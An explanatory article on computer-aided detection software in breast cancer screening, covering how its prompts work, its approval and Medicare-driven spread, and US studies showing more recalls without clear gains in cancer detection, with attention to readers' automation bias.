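# Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography as Evidence about Humans Checking Machine Flags

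## How mammograms are screened and what the software adds

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. It reached US clinics in 1998. The reader, the radiologist or other trained professional who interprets the image, still makes the decision. As with any arrangement in which a machine flags and a human checks, the question is whether the two together do better than the human alone.

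That is hard to find out, because someone has to know the right answer for every case, including the ones that neither the machine nor the human picked out. Breast screening is one of the few fields where someone does. Each examination ends in a recorded decision, and a cancer that the reader missed usually comes to light later and enters a cancer registry. A US research network, the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), links mammograms to those registries, and its *Performance Measures* cover 3,693,799 examinations from 2011 to 2021. This record is useful to people who worry about how well military analysts check targets proposed by an algorithm, because the division of labour looks similar and it is much harder to get an independent account of what was really at the target.

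### The reader's task

Screening is for women who have no symptoms. A standard examination produces four images, two of each breast, which the reader searches mainly for masses and for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can accompany a cancer. When CAD arrived, the images were still on film, and readers hung them on a lightbox or motorised viewer and often examined them with a magnifying glass. The reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. These are more X-ray views or an ultrasound scan and, for some women, a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of the tissue.

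The number of people who read each mammogram varies by country. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two readers interpret each mammogram and a consensus discussion or an arbitrator settles any disagreement. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading over single reading, and suggest that each reader interpret between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year. In the United States, one reader normally decides alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, reported in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for one early CAD system that double reading increased sensitivity by 5 to 15% but was uncommon. Software that offered a second look had an obvious appeal for clinics with a single reader.

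### Counting hits and misses

If the reader recalls a woman, follow-up tests usually establish whether she has cancer, but if the reader clears her, researchers have to wait to find out. Under the usual US rule, an all-clear counts as a missed cancer if the woman is diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months of the mammogram and before her next screening, and as correct otherwise. Biopsy results and registry entries together make up the ground truth, an independent record of which women had cancer.

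The 12-month limit is a convention, and it misclassifies some cases. A fast-growing tumour that nobody could have seen on the day counts as a miss, while a slow one that was visible but surfaces after two years counts as no cancer. This happens with and without the software, so it probably distorts a comparison less than it distorts the absolute figures.

*National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) gives US rates for 2011 to 2018. The table applies its rates for ordinary two-dimensional digital mammograms to 1,000 women, each screened once. The numbers for cancer-free women are calculated by subtraction.

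| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer within 12 months | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled | 5.3 | 97.7 | 103 |
| Not recalled | 0.8 | 896.2 | 897 |
| Total | 6.1 | 993.9 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of cases that contain what the reader is looking for, is 6.1 in 1,000 here, or about 0.6%. At that rate, a reader who checks 3,500 mammograms a year encounters about 21 cancers. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls, which is 5.3 out of 6.1, or about 87%. Specificity is the share of cancer-free women whom the reader does not recall, which is 896.2 out of 993.9, or 90%.

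Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer. Of the 103 women the reader recalls, 5.3 have cancer, or about 5%. Roughly 19 recalls in 20 are therefore false alarms, even though the reader correctly clears about nine in ten healthy women. This is because prevalence is low. When 994 women in 1,000 have no cancer, a 10% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are cancers. Low prevalence also makes the percentage of correct decisions useless as a score, since a reader who recalled nobody would be right 99.4% of the time.

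Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. A reader who recalls women for anything faintly odd will catch more cancers but also frighten more healthy women, without being any more skilled. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a way to separate skill from willingness to recall. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) as the threshold for recall moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that, given one mammogram with cancer and one without, the reader finds the one with cancer more suspicious. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1.0. The area can't be calculated from the table alone because the table covers only one threshold, so researchers estimate it from graded ratings or from many readers whose thresholds differ. It matters for CAD because prompts give a reader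 reasons to recall more women, which could raise sensitivity without any improvement in skill.

Readers also differ a good deal in sensitivity. Among 104 US radiologists whose exams between 2007 and 2013 included at least 30 cancers each, the 10th percentile for sensitivity was 80.7% and the 90th was 93.8%, according to BCSC's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams*. A study of CAD has to separate the software's effect from that variation.

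### From film to prompt

In 2002 the FDA reviewed Second Look, a system made by CADx Medical Systems. According to the agency's summary, an operator feeds the films into a digitiser, which scans them with a laser and produces a digital copy. Two detection programs then process the copy.

The program for microcalcifications brightens small white spots, separates them from the background by comparing local brightness, and analyses the shape of each one. It keeps the spots that resemble those in malignant regions and groups them into clusters of more than three, each spot within 3 millimetres of another. The program for masses filters a coarser version of the image so that bright, roughly round regions stand out, then compares their size and shape with reference values.

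In the last stage, the software pools the candidates from all of the woman's images, scores each for its likelihood of being malignant in the context of the others, and keeps only the likeliest. It marks each of these on the image with a prompt, which is a rectangle for a cluster and an ellipse for a mass. Second Look showed its prompts on a paper printout, while the ImageChecker M1000, an older competing system from R2 Technology of California, showed them on video monitors.

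The software's sensitivity is the share of cancers that it marks in the right place, and its specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that it leaves unmarked. A maker can raise one by moving the cut-off in the last stage, but this lowers the other. The early makers chose higher sensitivity. Second Look correctly marked 791 of 930 known cancers, or 85%. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, cites a sensitivity of up to 90% for ImageChecker and, in one study, an average of 2.06 prompts per case.

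For the 1,000 women in the table, those figures mean about 2,060 prompts, with five or six cancers among them, most of which the reader would have found anyway. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar calculation with the most optimistic estimate of the benefit, a 20% gain in sensitivity. Even with that gain, the software would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and place between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. Each false mark takes the reader only a few seconds, but a reader who dismisses thousands of them for every useful one has good reason to expect the next to be false too.

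This software is much weaker than current AI. Its designers specified by hand what to look for, such as brightness, roundness and spacing. Deep neural networks learn their own features from example images, and they have outperformed systems with hand-designed features in computer vision since 2012, according to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*. In *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* (2019), Mayo, Kent and colleagues ran a later version of ImageChecker and an early deep-learning system on the same 245 mammograms. The deep-learning system placed 69% fewer false marks per image and left 48% of the cancer-free cases unmarked, compared with 17% for ImageChecker. Both systems marked all three cancers in the set, but three are far too few to compare their sensitivity, and the deep-learning system is now old too. As of July 2026, the European Commission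 guidelines favour AI support for double reading but advise against replacing two readers with one reader and AI. The expert group rated the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low.

### Read first, then look at the prompts

The approved use of CAD follows a fixed order. The reader first examines the mammogram as usual and decides whether to recall the woman, and only then sees the prompts. The approval order for ImageChecker, in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) database, describes a system that draws the radiologist's attention to regions after the initial reading. The reader then rechecks each marked spot on the original image and makes the final decision. Second Look's instructions added that a case without marks did not need rechecking, and that the reader must base the decision on the mammogram and the clinical information, never on the printout.

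If readers keep to this order, the software can only add to what they found on the first pass. The FDA therefore concluded that Second Look, when used as labelled, did not increase the potential for missed cancers. Instructions on a label cannot guarantee the two conditions this conclusion depends on. Readers must search as carefully on the first pass as they would with no prompts to come, and they must never drop a recall they had already decided on because the printout is clean.

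Researchers who study automation describe two kinds of error that a machine's output can lead a person to make, omission and commission. Alberdi and colleagues take these terms from a 1998 study of pilots in a simulated flight. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine did not flag something. For example, the software leaves a visible mass in the left breast unmarked, and a reader who would have recalled the woman without the software clears her because there is no mark. A commission error is an action taken because of a wrong flag. For example, the software marks a harmless lymph node near the armpit, and the reader recalls the woman because of it. Both errors can result from automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants.

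In the table, an omission error moves a woman with cancer from the top row to the bottom one, and a commission error moves a healthy woman from the bottom row to the top. Counting mistakes is not enough to prove that either has happened, because both definitions require the software's output to have caused the mistake. A reader may miss an unprompted cancer, meaning one that the software failed to mark, simply because it is faint, which may also be why the software missed it. To establish an omission error, researchers need to know how the same or similar readers judge the same cancers without the software. They also need a rule for partial failures. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) count a cancer as missed by the software if it placed no prompts or placed them only in the wrong areas. If one prompt falls on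 the cancer, they count the output as correct, however many false prompts there are.

### Approval and the evidence behind it

The original case for CAD was that prompts could help readers notice cancers they would otherwise overlook. When it announced the approval of ImageChecker in June 1998, the FDA (1998) estimated that US screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it found. In about half of the missed cases the reader had overlooked the signs, and in the other half the signs looked benign. The agency said ImageChecker raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88.

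*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) reports test-set evidence. The study started from 1,083 mammograms on which screening had found a cancer, and gathered 427 earlier mammograms from before the diagnosis. In hindsight, the cancer was visible on 286 of the 427. Panels of radiologists read these 286 blind and judged that 115 had warranted a recall. The software marked the cancer's location on 89 of the 115, or 77%. Separately, 14 radiologists had a recall rate of 8.3% before the system was in place and 7.6% afterwards, so the prompts did not seem to cause a large increase in false alarms.

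From this Burhenne concluded that prompting could have reduced the missed cancers by 77%. That figure is an upper limit, because the 89 correct marks came from running the software over old films, and the estimate assumes that a reader would have acted on every one while still dismissing the false marks nearby. The FDA may already have allowed for this in its more modest claim. If the software catches 77% of the ten overlooked cancers in every 100, it adds 7.7 to the 80, which is "almost 88", although the announcement does not include the arithmetic.

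A British trial of ImageChecker shows how much such estimates can differ from what readers do. Fifty readers judged 180 cases with and without prompts. Sixty of the cases were cancers, a far higher share than in ordinary practice. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, without prompts, 741 of the readers' 2,994 decisions about cancers were wrong. In 314 of those wrong decisions, the software had marked the cancer correctly. If the readers had made full use of those marks, their error rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%, but the trial found no significant change. With prompts, readers still missed some correctly marked cancers, and they missed others that they had caught without the software.

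Second Look's maker used a more cautious estimate in 2002. Of 177 cancers that readers had missed, the software marked 62.7%. The maker then weighted each marked cancer according to how many of three radiologists had wanted further tests when they read the film blind. That left the equivalent of 80.3 cancers, or 26.2% of all the misses that might have been visible. This calculation is better, but again no reader made a decision while seeing the prompts.

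Readers did see the prompts in a companion study, where ten radiologists interpreted 3,946 mammograms and then looked at the printouts. They recommended further tests or follow-up for 657 women before seeing the prompts and for 20 more afterward. The FDA summary gives no cancer results for those 20 women. The radiologists knew during the first reading that prompts would follow, so the comparison could not detect whether this changed how carefully they searched. Their rate of recommending further tests or follow-up before seeing the prompts was 16.6%, higher than the 13.3% the same radiologists had recorded in earlier months. The FDA treated the difference as ordinary variation, which it may have been.

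### Payment and spread

Approval alone did little to spread CAD, which US readers used on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, raised its extra payment for the software to $17.14 per mammogram, and the next year to $19.13 (AuntMinnie, *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement*, 2003). Use among Medicare patients rose from around 5% to about 27% within two years (Nafziger, *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*, 2010).

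Medicare billing records show that CAD use kept rising. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) reports 2.26 million CAD readings among 5.73 million screening mammograms in 2004, and 4.31 million among 5.83 million, or 74%, in 2008. Private offices used the software more than hospitals, 81% against 70%. Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year. When the first large study of CAD's accuracy in ordinary US practice came out in 2007, readers were already using it on millions of women a year.

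## What happened when US clinics adopted the software

That first large study, led by Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, appeared in April 2007 and used BCSC records. After clinics adopted CAD, their readers recalled noticeably more healthy women and found about as many cancers as before. Fenton's group published a larger study in 2011 and one on older women in 2013, and Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms in 2015. Neither the 2011 study nor the 2015 study found that readers were more accurate with the software than without it.

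### Seven facilities before and after

For the 2007 study, Fenton's group collected 429,345 screening mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado. The mammograms came from 222,135 women, of whom 2,351 received a breast cancer diagnosis within a year of screening. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years. All seven used ImageChecker, and six ran it on every screening mammogram. By the end of the study, the seven facilities had used it for an average of 18 months.

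The table converts the rates at those seven facilities into numbers per 1,000 women, each screened once. The second row is calculated by subtraction.

| Per 1,000 women | Before CAD | With CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled | 101 | 132 |
| Recalled, no cancer found | 97 | 128 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found by screening | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| of which invasive | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| of which ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.17 | 1.57 |

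Readers recalled about 30 more women in every 1,000, and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Readers found 0.05 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one more per 20,000, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The detection rate stayed flat despite this rise because cancer was slightly less common among the women screened in the CAD period (5.0 per 1,000 against 5.2). Only 156 cancers fell in that period. Readers caught 131 of them, and at the old sensitivity they would have caught about six fewer. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity with CAD ran from 77.3% to 89.4%. The evidence for the fall in specificity is much stronger, because it comes from more than 31,000 cancer-free mammograms.

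Fenton's group calculated that, if the gain in sensitivity was real, the software led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer detected.

To separate skill from willingness to recall, the group also estimated the area under the ROC curve, which was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. This means that a reader comparing one mammogram with cancer and one without would correctly identify the one with cancer about 92 times in 100 without the software and 87 times with it. This result is weaker evidence than the before-and-after figures because it draws on all 43 facilities, so it mostly compares the seven adopters with other facilities that had different radiologists and patients. The group adjusted for the women's age, breast density and time since their last mammogram, and for the radiologists' experience, but could not adjust for differences that nobody had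 recorded.

The seven facilities' low starting point can explain only part of the rise in their recall rate after they adopted CAD. Before adoption, they recalled 10.1% of women, compared with 11.2% at the 36 facilities that never adopted it, and a group that starts out unusually low tends to move back towards the average. That alone would have raised their rate to about 11%, but it rose to 13.2%.

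The mix of cancers also shifted toward ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still confined to a milk duct. Some cases become invasive cancer and some never do, and nobody can reliably tell which from the image. DCIS often shows up as microcalcifications, which CAD marks well. It made up 28% of the cancers found before clinics adopted CAD and 37% afterwards, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. Taken separately, the fall in invasive cancers and the rise in DCIS could each have been due to chance.

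Radiologists disagreed about whether finding more DCIS is good. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist at a breast clinic in Rochester, New York, said in Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical computer aided detection* (2007) that the clinic biopsies DCIS and is glad to find it early. The opposing worry is overdiagnosis, which means detecting and treating disease that would never have troubled the woman. The 2007 data can't resolve this disagreement because one year of follow-up is too short to show which cases would have progressed.

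### More cancers to count

Ferris Hall, who wrote the editorial accompanying the 2007 study, called the study the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening so far and its results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. But 156 cancers was a small number to base a judgement on, and the seven facilities had been early adopters.

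In 2011, Fenton's group published another study, covering about 1.6 million film mammograms taken between 1998 and 2006 at 90 facilities in seven states. Of those facilities, 25 had adopted CAD. According to NEJM Clinician, 1,013 of the 7,722 women with cancer had been screened with it. The two studies are probably not independent, because both used BCSC facilities and their years overlap.

The harm was much smaller than in 2007. Sensitivity did not change, but according to *JNCI*, Health Imaging's news report on the study, specificity at the adopting facilities fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That is five more women recalled per 1,000, about a sixth of the 2007 figure. At facilities that never adopted CAD, the recall rate fell from 9.3% to 9.1% over the same years, so a general trend towards more recalls does not explain the rise.

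The detection rate fell from 3.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD to 3.2 after, the journalist Yee (2011) reports in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*. The drop was in invasive cancers (2.8 to 2.3), while DCIS changed little (0.8 to 0.9). The sensitivity figures don't suggest that the software caused cancers to be missed. The detection rate is sensitivity multiplied by the rate of cancer among the women screened, so if sensitivity did not change, the most likely explanation is that fewer of the women screened in the later period had cancer.

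The 2011 study also tested whether CAD helped readers find invasive cancers earlier, which would be a benefit even if the total number found stayed the same. It apparently did not. The average invasive tumour measured 18.6 millimetres before CAD and 19.4 after. The share at stage 1, the earliest invasive stage, was 60% before and 58% after, and the share that had not reached the lymph nodes was 73% before and 74% after.

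In 2013 the group turned to Medicare records linked to cancer registries, covering 163,099 women aged 67 to 89 and 409,459 mammograms. It used odds ratios to compare women screened at facilities with CAD to women screened at facilities without it. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in the other, so 1 means no difference, and 1.17 means a rare outcome is roughly 17% more common. Yee reports in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* that the ratio for a DCIS diagnosis was 1.17 with CAD, while invasive cancer was equally common in both groups. Women in the CAD group also had more follow-up, with ratios of 1.28 for diagnostic mammograms and 1.10 for biopsies.

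One result in the 2013 study favours CAD. Women in the CAD group were slightly more likely to have stage 1 cancer (odds ratio 1.06) and slightly less likely to have cancer at stages 2 to 4 (0.92), as would be expected if prompts helped readers find some invasive cancers sooner. The effect is small, it comes from a comparison of different clinics, and no similar effect appeared in the 2011 study, which covered a broader age range. Still, it is a reason not to say that CAD did no good. Fenton thought that treating the extra DCIS probably prevents an invasive cancer in a woman in her 40s, but that the benefit is questionable for a woman of 80.

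### Digital mammograms and practised readers

By 2015 US clinics had largely moved from film to digital images. Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital screening mammograms that 271 radiologists at 66 BCSC facilities had interpreted between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 of the mammograms and read the other 129,807 without it. Of the 323,973 women screened, 3,159 were diagnosed with cancer within 12 months of a screening and before their next one.

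Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Readers found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Unlike in the earlier studies, recalls were no higher with CAD. Readers recalled 8.7% of women with it and 9.1% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. They found more DCIS with CAD (1.2 per 1,000 women against 0.9), as in the 2007 and 2013 studies, but no more invasive cancer. The ROC analysis covered the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram with cancer, and measured only the part of the curve within the observed range of false-alarm rates. By this measure, accuracy was statistically significantly lower with CAD (0.84) than without it (0.88).

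This study had enough cancers to set an upper limit on the benefit. The adjusted odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 1.10. Starting from 87.3% without CAD, that range corresponds to a sensitivity of about 80% to 88% with it. The data therefore fit a loss of several percentage points, no effect, or a gain of one point, but they don't fit the large gains suggested by the early test-set studies.

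Lehman's group then separately analyzed the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without, often because they worked at more than one site. Comparing each radiologist's own readings with and without CAD removes differences in skill between radiologists. In this subgroup, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without (adjusted odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Specificity hardly differed, at 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without.

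If that gap is real, it is alarming, because the same readers missed more cancers when they used the software. Lehman's group said the finding worried them and pointed to evidence that readers overlook cancers more often when the software fails to mark them. Experimenters have tested this effect directly. Lehman's group also warned that the finding came from a subgroup analysis and should be interpreted cautiously.

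There are good reasons to take the warning seriously. The upper end of the interval is almost 1. The typical radiologist in the subgroup read 93% of mammograms with CAD, so only 45,990 mammograms were read without it. At the rate the study found among all mammograms read without CAD, those would contain about 226 cancers, and the difference between 89.6% and 83.3% would be about 14 women. The same radiologists read both sets of mammograms, but the clinics and patients differed. Clinics may have used CAD more on mammograms that were hard to read, a possibility that Lehman's group raised. The subgroup result is a reason to run a proper experiment on missed cancers, but on its own it is weak evidence that CAD causes them.

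### Thousands of prompts to dismiss

In the best case Lehman's group calculated, CAD finds one extra cancer and places 2,000 to 4,000 false prompts per 1,000 women. Their data don't support a gain that large, so the real ratio is probably worse. But even from the best case, we can infer how readers must have been treating the prompts.

In the 2015 study, readers using CAD recalled 87 women per 1,000, of whom about 83 did not have cancer. False prompts certainly did not cause all 83 of those recalls, since readers without the software recalled just as many women. But even if they had, at one prompt per recall, the readers would still have dismissed at least 96% of the false prompts if there were 2,000 per 1,000 women, and 98% if there were 4,000.

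The before-and-after studies give a rough idea of how often a false prompt changed a reader's mind. At about two prompts per woman, the 31 extra recalls per 1,000 in the 2007 study work out at one for every 65 false prompts, and the five in the 2011 study at one for every 400. Readers rejected nearly everything the software flagged, but it flagged so much that the recall rate still rose.

Readers' habit of dismissing prompts makes sense. Most correct prompts mark cancers the reader has already noticed. The prompts that could change a decision are on spots the reader has looked at and passed over, and at best only about one in 2,000 of those marks a cancer. Readers normally recall women when the chance of cancer is around 5%, a hundred times higher, so a prompt alone gives them almost no reason to act. Unless the spot looks suspicious on a second look, the sensible decision is to move on,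 and readers give the rare useful prompt the same few seconds as the others.

Robert Nishikawa, a University of Chicago physicist who worked on CAD and defended it, saw the problem much the same way. He described a second cause of distrust to Yeager in *In CAD We Trust?*. Designers train the software to mark cancers, so it often leaves unmarked the benign spots that a radiologist finds suspicious, and the radiologist concludes that it misses things. Nishikawa wanted clinics to review every cancer they had missed, and was almost certain they would find some that the software had marked and the reader had ignored. Readers almost never get that feedback in daily work. They see false prompts at once, but learn that they wrongly dismissed a cancer only months later, if at all.

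### What the critics said

Most of the radiologists who commented on the 2007 study rejected it. Destounis told Diagnostic Imaging that it "was set up to fail". Some complaints were about timing, namely that the software was an old version and that readers new to CAD tend to recall too many women until they get used to it.

The evidence gives little support to the objection that radiologists were still learning to use CAD. Fenton's group had already repeated the 2007 analysis without the first three months of CAD use at each facility, and the results were similar. Lehman's group left out each radiologist's entire first year and found no difference. Inexperience may explain some of the extra recalls in 2007, since the increase was smaller in 2011 and absent in 2015, but it doesn't explain why experienced readers found no more cancers with CAD.

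The objection that the studies tested old software is harder to answer. When the 2011 study came out, Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, objected that its data stopped in 2006 and that the technology had improved a great deal since (Yee, *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*). Lehman's study addressed the switch to digital images, but its data stopped in 2009. Studies that wait for cancer registry data will always evaluate software that its makers have since updated. Still, the studies run from the film systems of 1998 to the digital systems of 2009, and they don't show reading improving as the software improved during those years.

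Fenton's group calculated in 2007 that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, to measure the effect on sensitivity properly. No study quite achieved that even split, but the number of cancers among women screened with CAD rose from 156 in the first study to 1,013 in the second and 2,520 in Lehman's. None of the three found a significant gain in sensitivity.

None of the researchers assigned CAD at random, so the clinics with and without it differed in other ways. Nishikawa objected in particular to the 2007 accuracy figures, which pooled the seven adopters with the 36 other facilities, and thought the ROC curve looked wrong. His objection to the pooling is reasonable. Diagnostic Imaging also reports that he described the CAD readers as the more experienced group, but the study's data show the opposite. Radiologists with under ten years of experience read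 27% of the mammograms at the adopting facilities after CAD arrived, and 17% at the others. In Lehman's study, non-Hispanic white women made up 83% of those screened with CAD and 49% of those screened without it. The analysis adjusted for this but could not adjust for the radiologists' experience. The only large randomised trial that Lehman's group cites took place in England and was designed to answer a different question, whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it.

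Nishikawa also objected to using detection rates at all. In a 2011 conference talk, covered in AuntMinnie's *CARS* (2011), he argued that a before-and-after comparison can't show a higher detection rate even if CAD works well. For example, suppose 100 new cancers appear in a town each year, readers miss 20% of them, and every missed cancer turns up at the next year's screening. The readers then get software that halves the number they miss.

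| | Cancers present | Found | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each year without CAD | 100 new + 20 left over | 80 + 20 = 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 new + 20 left over | 90 + 20 = 110 | 10 |
| Each later year with CAD | 100 new + 10 left over | 90 + 10 = 100 | 10 |

After a one-year increase, readers find 100 cancers a year, as before, because they can't find more cancers than the town produces. But ten women a year now learn of their cancer a year sooner. So a flat detection rate, such as the 4.15 and 4.20 in the 2007 study, doesn't prove that the software failed.

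The argument is correct, and it also weakens sensitivity as a measure, though less obviously. Lehman's group used the usual 12-month rule, so a cancer that a reader overlooked and then found at the next screening did not count as a miss. If CAD mainly helped readers find such slow-growing cancers, the sensitivity figures would not show it.

Nishikawa said that researchers should look at the size and stage of the cancers instead. Fenton's group did so in 2011 and found no improvement, but in 2013 it found the small shift towards stage 1. Cancers found between screenings should also become less common if CAD helps readers catch more of them in time. Lehman's study found 0.76 such cancers per 1,000 women with CAD and 0.62 without. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of a fall. Nishikawa's argument allows that CAD may help modestly in finding cancers earlier, but there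 is little evidence that it does.

Nishikawa preferred studies that record each reader's decision twice, once before the prompts appear and once after. He calculated that CAD raised sensitivity by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4% across seven large studies of this kind. He acknowledged that radiologists who know prompts are coming may take less care on the first look, which would make the software appear more useful than it is.

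### Readers who skipped the procedure

Nobody in these studies knew whether readers followed the approved order, in which they search the mammogram and reach a decision before seeing any prompts. CAD's defenders thought that many did not. Carl D'Orsi, vice chair of the breast imaging commission of the American College of Radiology, told Diagnostic Imaging of anecdotal reports that some radiologists used the software as the primary reader. Bonnie Rush, who ran a breast-imaging consultancy in San Diego, complained in 2011 about radiologists who looked at the marks before the images. Yee reports that Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh suspected readers had grown complacent and might have stopped following up subtle masses, even though they knew that CAD was worse at marking these than calcifications.

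Fenton largely agreed. He thought some radiologists were noticing a suspicious area and then deciding against a recall because the software had not marked it. That would be an omission error, and it would break one of the two conditions behind the FDA's judgement that CAD would not cause missed cancers. Fenton suggested to Yee that this behaviour would also help explain why small studies with a strict protocol had found a benefit that large studies of ordinary practice had not.

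This is a fair defence of the software, and it may well be right, though nobody had measured how common the misuse was. It does little to defend the combination of software and readers, because a clinic's results depend on how its readers use the prompts in practice, whatever the procedure on the label. If readers with every professional reason to be careful don't follow that procedure, their lapses are part of the effect of installing the software. The large studies can't separate the possible causes, because skipped first readings, ignored correct prompts and misplaced trust in an unmarked image would all produce the same disappointing averages. Telling them apart takes experiments in which researchers control what the software marks.

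### The end of separate payment

The early studies did not slow the spread of CAD. By 2012, 83% of screening mammograms in the BCSC were digital and read with the software. Yee quotes an editorial on the 2011 study in which Donald Berry, a biostatistician at MD Anderson Cancer Center, gave several reasons for the spread, none of which depended on the software's accuracy. Manufacturers built CAD into digital mammography machines, and Medicare paid $16.50 for each use in 2008. The marks also comforted readers, perhaps without justification, and could serve as a defence in a malpractice suit.

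By the time of Lehman's study, Medicare's extra payment for CAD had dropped to about $7 per examination, while many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman's group questioned why anyone should still charge for CAD. In a commentary on their results, Fenton called on Congress to rescind Medicare coverage of it, according to MDedge's *Computer-aided detection fails to improve mammographic accuracy*.

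On 1 January 2017, new mammogram billing codes that also cover CAD replaced the separate codes for CAD, according to a notice from the insurer EmblemHealth (2016). RACmonitor's *Radiology question for the week of January 23, 2017* (2017) explains that Medicare announced it would keep its own older codes for another year because its claims system could not handle the new ones, but reworded them to match. Nevada Medicaid's *Replacement of Codes for Analog and Digital Mammography Exams* (2018) lists the new codes, which describe a mammogram "including computer-aided detection when performed".

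Clinics therefore lost the extra fee for using CAD, but Medicare's proposed rule for 2017 would combine CAD with mammography without reducing payments, according to AuntMinnie's *Proposed 2017 MPFS is a mixed bag for radiology*. A clinic could bill the same code whether or not its radiologists used CAD.

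## Studies in which prompts helped a single reader

The best evidence for CAD comes from studies that compare the same reader's decisions with and without prompts. In a sequential study, the reader examines a mammogram without prompts and records a decision, then looks at the prompts and may change that decision. If the reader recalls a woman with cancer only at the second step, researchers credit the detection to the software. Because both decisions involve the same woman and reader, researchers don't have to adjust for differences between clinics, which was the main difficulty for Fenton's group and Lehman and colleagues. Recording the first decision also makes readers follow the approved order.

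### Eight more cancers in Plano

Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey published the best-known sequential study in 2001. At a breast centre in Plano, Texas, one of two experienced radiologists read the mammograms of each of 12,860 women, then went back over the areas that ImageChecker had marked. The radiologists found 41 cancers before seeing the prompts and eight more afterwards, a gain of 20%, according to Oncology News International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%*. The software missed nine of the 41 cancers that the radiologists had found unaided.

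The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, so about 154 more women were recalled. One in 19 of them had cancer, about the same proportion as among the women recalled at the first look. Fenton's group had estimated 157 extra recalls for each additional cancer, about eight times as many. The share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%. The Plano radiologists seem to have been good at telling useful prompts from useless ones, as the makers of CAD had hoped.

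All eight extra cancers were at stage 0 or 1, compared with 30 of the first 41. Finding cancers this early is good news, but any at stage 0 were DCIS and may have been overdiagnosed.

Eight is such a small number that, allowing for chance alone, the true gain could be anywhere from about 8% to 38%. Nishikawa estimated that fewer than one in 1,000 screened women has a cancer that the reader misses and the software could catch. He concluded that CAD studies need to be at least five times as large as other screening studies, according to AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011).

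### How careful was the first look?

Nishikawa acknowledged that readers who expect prompts may take less care on the first read, and that a sequential study cannot detect this. He said a radiologist in a busy clinic might skim the mammogram, check the prompts, and only then read it properly.

Alberdi and colleagues suggested a subtler version. Suppose a reader notices a faint, ambiguous area. Without CAD, the reader would recall the woman to be safe, but because the prompts will soon provide more evidence, the reader provisionally clears her. If the software then leaves the area unmarked, the decision stands. The reader has followed the approved order and never dropped a recall, yet the woman goes home because the clinic uses CAD. If the area is cancer, a sequential study would record that the reader missed it and the software did not mark it.

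The table shows how much this could matter. It assumes that a reader without CAD would find 80 of 100 women with cancer, and that prompts lead the reader to find two in five of the cancers missed on the first look, in line with the FDA's original estimate of the benefit.

| | First look as careful as without CAD | Somewhat less careful | Much less careful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found before prompts | 80 | 75 | 65 |
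| Added after prompts | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Total found | 88 | 85 | 79 |
| Gain in a sequential study | 10% | 13% | 22% |
| Real change from 80 | +8 | +5 | −1 |

The measured gain is largest in the last column, even though CAD does slight harm there, because a reader who is careless on the first look misses more cancers that the prompts can then mark.

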